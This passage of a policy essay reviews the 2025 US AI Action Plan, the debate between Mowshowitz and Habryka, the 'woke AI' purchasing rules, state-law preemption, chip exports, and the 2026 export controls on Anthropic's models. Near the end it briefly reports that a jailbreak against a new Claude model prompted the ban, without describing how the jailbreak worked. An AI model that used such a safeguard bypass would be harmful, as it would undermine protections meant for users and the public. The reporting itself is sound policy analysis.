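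The order does not address his second question. The government answered it ten days later by barring foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw the model, which was already public, and could not restore it until July 1. OpenAI then limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took both cases as proof that the voluntary program was really "involuntary licensing". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the left.

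So the government will act on a bad result, or at least on a fear of one, but outsiders cannot tell how bad the result has to be. On August 3, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework had met its deadline but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen them. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models it covered. Mowshowitz had wanted tests that mattered, but a developer can hardly prepare for a test if it does not know what failing would mean.

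Mowshowitz had also wanted broader testing of Chinese models. One chapter of the plan calls for CAISI to check them for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which he thought was "great" but only one of many things to worry about. Another chapter covers most of what he wanted. It calls for CAISI to look for security flaws, backdoors and "other malicious behavior" in rivals' systems, and to assess what those systems can do and how widely Americans use them. A month before the plan came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given CAISI the job of evaluating rivals' systems (House Science Committee, 2026). CAISI's report on DeepSeek, published about two months after the plan, compared the company's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and censorship.

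### Habryka's objection

Mowshowitz's review also appeared on LessWrong, where it drew a long and angry reply from Oliver Habryka, who runs the site. Habryka called the plan close to the worst piece of policy work he had seen and could not understand why so many people who feared AI were praising it. He compared himself to an analyst who has spent his career trying to prevent nuclear war and sees his colleagues applaud a government plan to triple its arsenal because the plan also has a line about iodine supplements.

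Mowshowitz's main argument was that in a document like this, "the rhetoric is the central substance." The plan binds nobody, and most of its proposals are vague, so officials will fill in the details according to its general direction. He expected them to drop any proposal that turned out to conflict with that direction and to add new ones that suited it.

Habryka thought the plan's direction was terrible. The plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and that winning it "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing". Habryka thought winning had a substantial chance of killing everyone. He would have preferred a plan that openly dismissed the risk of extinction, because a government that has made an argument can later discover that it was wrong. He would even have preferred one that mostly ignored the subject.

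Habryka also disliked many of the proposals. He went through all 30 chapters and judged about half of them bad. He liked the one on incident response, mildly approved of the interpretability and control research, and thought that helping the government use AI might be the best idea in the document. But he called faster permits for data centers and a bigger power grid "very bad", and said building more chip factories in America was even worse. The world's most advanced chips come from very few factories, most of them in Taiwan. Habryka thought this bottleneck would be governments' best means of enforcing any agreement to slow AI down, and the plan aimed to remove it.

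Mowshowitz answered that the rhetoric was terrible but better than he had expected, and that the prospects for a treaty were no worse than a week earlier. On the proposals, he found it "hard to think of how this report could have been better" given who had to approve it.

That is a good defense of the people who wrote the plan but a weaker one of the plan itself, as Habryka pointed out. People who hear that a plan is good don't usually think this means it was the least destructive one its writers could have gotten approved. Habryka was less fair in complaining that Mowshowitz had praised the plan with basically no caveats, since Mowshowitz ends his review by calling the rhetoric hostile and worrying that the plan ignores the most important concerns. But those remarks come at the end of a very long post, and many more people will have read its title.

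After the two men talked, Mowshowitz wrote that it was "a correct criticism" that he should have stressed how terrible he found both the rhetoric and the administration's overall path. He decided to do so in a later post, because few people would notice a change to the old one. Another commenter urged him not to, writing that plenty of people were already arguing about Trump and that Mowshowitz was more useful when he explained which policies would work and how to carry them out.

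### The qualification a week later

Mowshowitz corrected his emphasis about a week later in *The Week in AI Governance*, under a heading that called the proposals good and the rhetoric terrible. He would still be "actively happy" to see most of the proposals carried out. But he now accepted much of Habryka's main argument, writing that a document like this might have much of its effect through its rhetoric, even though it lacks legal force.

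He gave open models as an example. He thought the plan's proposals on them were almost reasonable, but a *Wall Street Journal* editorial had concluded from the plan that nothing mattered except beating China. He wrote that going down the path the rhetoric described was "quite likely to get us all killed." He also had a new worry that officials would take praise for the proposals as praise for the race, or as a sign that the plan was sufficient and they could ignore whatever it left out. Nearly all the reactions had been positive, including his own, so he was partly worried about the effect of his own praise.

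This answers the complaint that he had praised the plan too freely, but not Habryka's complaint about chips and data centers. Mowshowitz had favored faster building since March, and in the new post he criticized the administration for energy and immigration policies that worked against its own goals. He did not say why more computing power would be good if the race is likely to end in disaster. He may think China will keep building whatever America does, so restraint would only lose the lead. That is a serious argument, but Habryka's case was that the two countries should be trying to negotiate.

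In the post, Mowshowitz also pointed to a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, who think that the United States and China could verify limits on AI training if engineers first did the necessary research. Frontier AI needs thousands of specialized chips, so inspectors could watch the large data centers and leave other computers alone. If this is right, new American factories would do less damage to a future treaty than Habryka feared, because inspectors could monitor chips wherever they were made. Habryka's worry about time would remain, since more chips would also bring dangerous models sooner, and Baker warned that at the current pace there would be only "a few speculative options" in three years.

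Mowshowitz also wrote that nothing in the proposals themselves made future cooperation harder, which is too generous. One chapter tells American diplomats to use their position in international bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. In July he had criticized that chapter for leaving out safety, because he saw avoiding a race to the bottom as the whole point of international standards.

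Habryka's prediction that officials would drop whatever did not fit the race has not come true for testing. CAISI kept its role and signed up more companies, citing the plan, and within a year Trump had ordered a framework for early access that was not in the plan. The plan may deserve only part of the credit. The June order is entirely about hacking, which suggests that officials were more alarmed by what the newest models could do to computer networks than by anything written in 2025. Trump also opened the order by boasting that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

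## The rules on "woke AI", state laws and exports, and what became of them

Mowshowitz worried more about the plan's passages on ideological bias and state laws than about its export proposals, but in June 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's models.

### The "woke AI" order

The plan recommended that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an executive order to this effect the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality forbids them to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity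 and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find them.

The order covers only federal purchasing, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate AI in the private market. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its ideological judgments. It could show the agency its specifications, test results or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

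Mowshowitz had feared a repeat of the Biden administration's approach with the politics reversed, but the text made him "a lot less worried". He liked that it applied only to purchasing, and that it required agencies to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology rather than imposing a positive duty of fairness. Most importantly to him, disclosure made compliance "really easy", so he expected no change in what agencies buy.

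He also doubted that neutrality would give the White House the answers it wanted. He wrote that almost every AI model turns out roughly center-left and modestly libertarian because developers train them all on the same internet and the same reality. By his reasoning, a government that bans developers from deliberately slanting models will get models with those politics. His explanation is probably incomplete, since developers also train their models with human ratings and written principles, which can affect a model's politics too. Every model a company sells reflects such choices, and someone has to decide which of them were ideological.

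The word "truthful" could cause more trouble. In the order's opening section, Trump lists "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. Nick Moran, a commenter Mowshowitz quoted, asked what a truthful answer about transgender people would be under the order. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, who thought the two principles were reasonable, replied that stretching "truthfulness" that far would be a major overreach and that the White House budget office should rule it out. Mowshowitz agreed that people should start to worry if officials made such arguments. A company whose model the government considers untruthful cannot comply by publishing its system prompt, because the disclosure option applies only to neutrality.

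Congressional Democrats objected to the whole idea. They supported neutral models trained on facts and science, but said the administration's fixation on "anti-woke" inputs was "definitionally not neutral" and that the administration was telling developers to "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price". Mowshowitz found the text mild but thought it "highly reasonable" to worry that this was the intention. He was more worried a week later, after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) described plans for a "bias monitor" at CBS who would report to Trump. He asked readers to imagine a Democratic president doing the same to Fox.

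The Star's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press story, described the order as the first explicit US attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI and said it encourages companies to censor their chatbots. Purchasing records would not show that effect, because a company that sells much the same model to everyone might quietly retrain it to avoid a fight with the government, and agencies would keep buying it. So Mowshowitz's prediction about purchases could be right even if the Democrats were right about the pressure on developers.

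### How agencies applied it

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) came out on December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline. An agency buying a language model must ask for four things: the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes a company made to comply with foreign rules. They must amend existing contracts before extending them, but only "to the extent practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless the office renews it.

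The budget office restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and left out Trump's list of objectionable concepts. Arnold had also wanted it to define truthfulness narrowly, but it did not, so a later official could still try the broad reading.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argued that the rules were too weak to catch real bias, because companies evaluate themselves and most of the big developers already had contracts. Her organization and others had warned the budget office that xAI's Grok violated the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its use of Holocaust denial talking points. The government kept Grok, under an 18-month contract at 42 cents per agency, and the Pentagon offered it on a platform that more than three million people use. Kratsios had told senators that the repercussions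 for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote that the administration had not imposed any as of March 2026.

Mowshowitz's prediction held for at least the first eight months. The rules reached many contracts only later. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying them. In June, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, was still revising its standard AI clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that the new draft capped what a company would owe if its model were removed and let it try to fix problems before losing the contract. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had objections, including to the unbiased AI principles, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*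 (2026). GSA issued the clause around the end of September, according to Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026). The Pentagon sent its own buyers guidance in October, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). Two or three months are too few to tell whether the clause or the guidance will change what agencies buy.

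The government did act against one major developer, Anthropic, in 2026, but over a different dispute. The Pentagon had demanded that the company let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". After the two sides fell out, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that requires defense and intelligence agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company may have the power to disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on.

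Mowshowitz, in *Three Labs With a Plan and A Memorandum*, read this as "Anthropic is fired forever", softened by waivers of up to a year that agencies could keep renewing. He thought agencies might well renew them, since journalists had just reported that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive hacking. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), a Pentagon official said in September that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, although the commerce secretary had just indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune". The strongest political pressure on AI companies so far has come from a dispute over who decides how the military may use a model, rather than from the rules about bias, where Mowshowitz had looked for it in 2025.

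### State laws

The plan would also use federal money to discourage state regulation. Agencies would consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and would withhold it from states whose "burdensome" AI rules would waste it. In the same passage, the White House promised not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation."

The plan's approach to state AI laws was much milder than the moratorium Congress had just considered. The House had voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate took up a version tied to broadband funds, then removed it by 99 to 1 on July 1, three weeks before the plan came out. Under the plan, a state could keep any of its laws and would risk only some federal funding.

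Mowshowitz thought officials should already be considering whether a state's rules would waste federal money. His main concern was whether "burdensome" meant any cost at all. He would be happy if the government acted against laws on algorithmic discrimination, or rules that make it hard to build data centers and power lines. He would judge it by whether it left alone laws like New York's RAISE Act, a bill that required the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. He had reason to doubt that it would, since Trump had called for a single federal standard at the launch and told the industry that "you can't have one state holding you up." Mowshowitz wrote that people who ask for one standard in place of 50 often propose a federal standard that lets companies do as they like.

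The Democrats feared that states would have to give up protecting the public to keep their funding, while the federal government set no rules of its own. Mowshowitz called this a "highly valid thing to worry about", but he thought the danger came mostly from elsewhere in the administration.

Kratsios gave the administration's case in a talk that the policy analyst Peter Wildeford summarized and Mowshowitz answered point by point. Kratsios argued that a "patchwork of regulations" hurts startups most. This is a weak argument against the RAISE Act, which exempts small developers, though a company with five employees can't track 50 sets of rules as easily as Google can. Kratsios also argued that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI in their own fields, and accepted that a lasting solution would need an act of Congress. Mowshowitz replied that a uniform federal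 standard would be great, but the administration had "no intention of even pretending to meaningfully pursue one". He welcomed the retreat from banning state laws to discouraging them, but worried that the discouragement would become "rather extreme".

On December 11, 2025, the same day as the purchasing guidance, Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws. The order went well beyond the plan. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit can make legislatures more cautious.

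The order does not clearly pass Mowshowitz's test. The only state law it singled out was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the kind he was happy to see Washington oppose. But the Commerce Department's list also had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and safety laws like the RAISE Act rely heavily on disclosure. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws, with named exceptions for subjects such as child safety and data centers, but not for catastrophic risk. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month, after negotiating changes to it.

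Mowshowitz was right that the danger to state laws would come mainly from outside the plan and that the pressure would grow. He was too cynical in one respect, because in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a national standard that would override state laws. It is less clear whether the administration wanted that standard to bind anyone. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that when the administration announced an accord with the industry on superintelligence in September, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

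### Chips and the "tech stack"

Mowshowitz wrote "Bravo" about the plan's chapter on enforcing chip controls. The White House wanted to explore ways to check where exported chips are, have the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to catch violations, and add new controls on chipmaking equipment. He called the chapter a pleasant surprise because the same administration was letting Nvidia sell H20 chips to China.

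A week later he attacked those sales at length. He argued that factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so every chip sold to China is one that America does not have. Nvidia had reportedly just ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, which meant it would sell China newly made chips as well as old stock.

Kratsios thought the main problem with export controls was a lack of enforcement resources. He wanted strict limits on the best chips and licensed sales of weaker ones. According to Wildeford's summary, he was less concerned about smuggling than about Chinese front companies that use legally exported chips for large training runs. Sellers would have to know their customers and watch for suspiciously large computing jobs.

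Mowshowitz compared this to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. The rules barred Nvidia's B200 from China, yet it cost only about 50% more there than elsewhere, which suggested that smugglers were bringing in plenty. China also had a booming trade in repairing banned chips. Kratsios's approach would help against front companies, since a border check cannot reveal how a legally exported chip is being used. But it would do nothing about a smuggled chip in a Chinese data center, where no American company can see who the customer is.

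The plan and one of the July orders also called for a program to export "full-stack" packages of American chips, models, security and applications, with federal help for financing. Kratsios said foreign governments might otherwise run on an adversary's AI, and a ready-made package would make buying American simple. Mowshowitz answered that there is no "tech stack" in a meaningful sense, because customers can run almost any model on almost any advanced chip and switch "on an hour's notice". He added that China had no rival package to offer, citing estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China.

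A commenter objected that moving to another maker's chips takes months or years, because so much software depends on Nvidia's. This is a fair correction to "an hour's notice", but it barely strengthens the case for the export program. A country that buys Nvidia chips can run DeepSeek on them as easily as an American model, so selling it the chips does not tie it to the rest of the package. Kratsios's best argument was that a package is convenient. If governments stick with their first choice of model, as the Institute for Progress had warned, whoever makes the first easy offer may keep their business for years. Mowshowitz accepted that packages are useful but thought Microsoft, Google and others could sell them without government financing.

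The Commerce Department began the export program in October 2025 by asking the public how it should work. Chip policy moved further in the direction Mowshowitz opposed. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25%. In June 2026, Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude* described the administration as still "actively relaxing" its controls on chips for China. The enforcement chapter he had praised gave good advice, but better enforcement matters less when the government permits the sales.

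### Export controls on Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 that Friday evening, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that put both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone.

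Anthropic believed the reason was a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

David Sacks gave a different account. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a White House request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also said it was odd for Anthropic to dismiss a hole in the safeguards when the company had itself promoted Mythos as dangerous and asked for regulation.

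Mowshowitz thought the government's action was "deeply, deeply stupid" if taken at face value. Every usable model has some vulnerabilities, so the government has to judge how serious each one is, and he believed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. He compared the claim that Anthropic had asked for this to telling someone who complained of a cold house that they can't object when you burn it down. Dean Ball, who had helped write the plan, was baffled that an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would bar the British from America's best models. Mowshowitz said he would at least have understood the move if tighter chip controls had come with it. The move also made the export program harder to promote, since governments considering buying American AI had just seen Washington cut off a model without warning.

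Three days later, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested one benefit in *The Once And Future Fable #2*: nobody could still say that the government would never act against an AI company, because it had gone further than almost any safety advocate had dared to propose. He also admitted that the White House might turn out to be right about the threat, and warned against assuming that the company would be right next time.

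On June 26 the department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Reddie (2026) described in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining controls four days later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. Mowshowitz had predicted that Fable would almost certainly return, and noted that this administration often quietly reverses its most destructive decisions. Foreign researchers at Anthropic did lose access to the models they worked on, as he had feared, but only for two weeks.

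The legal basis for the controls remains doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but the department itself holds that potential access does not count as release, as noted in an essay in the Harvard Law Review.
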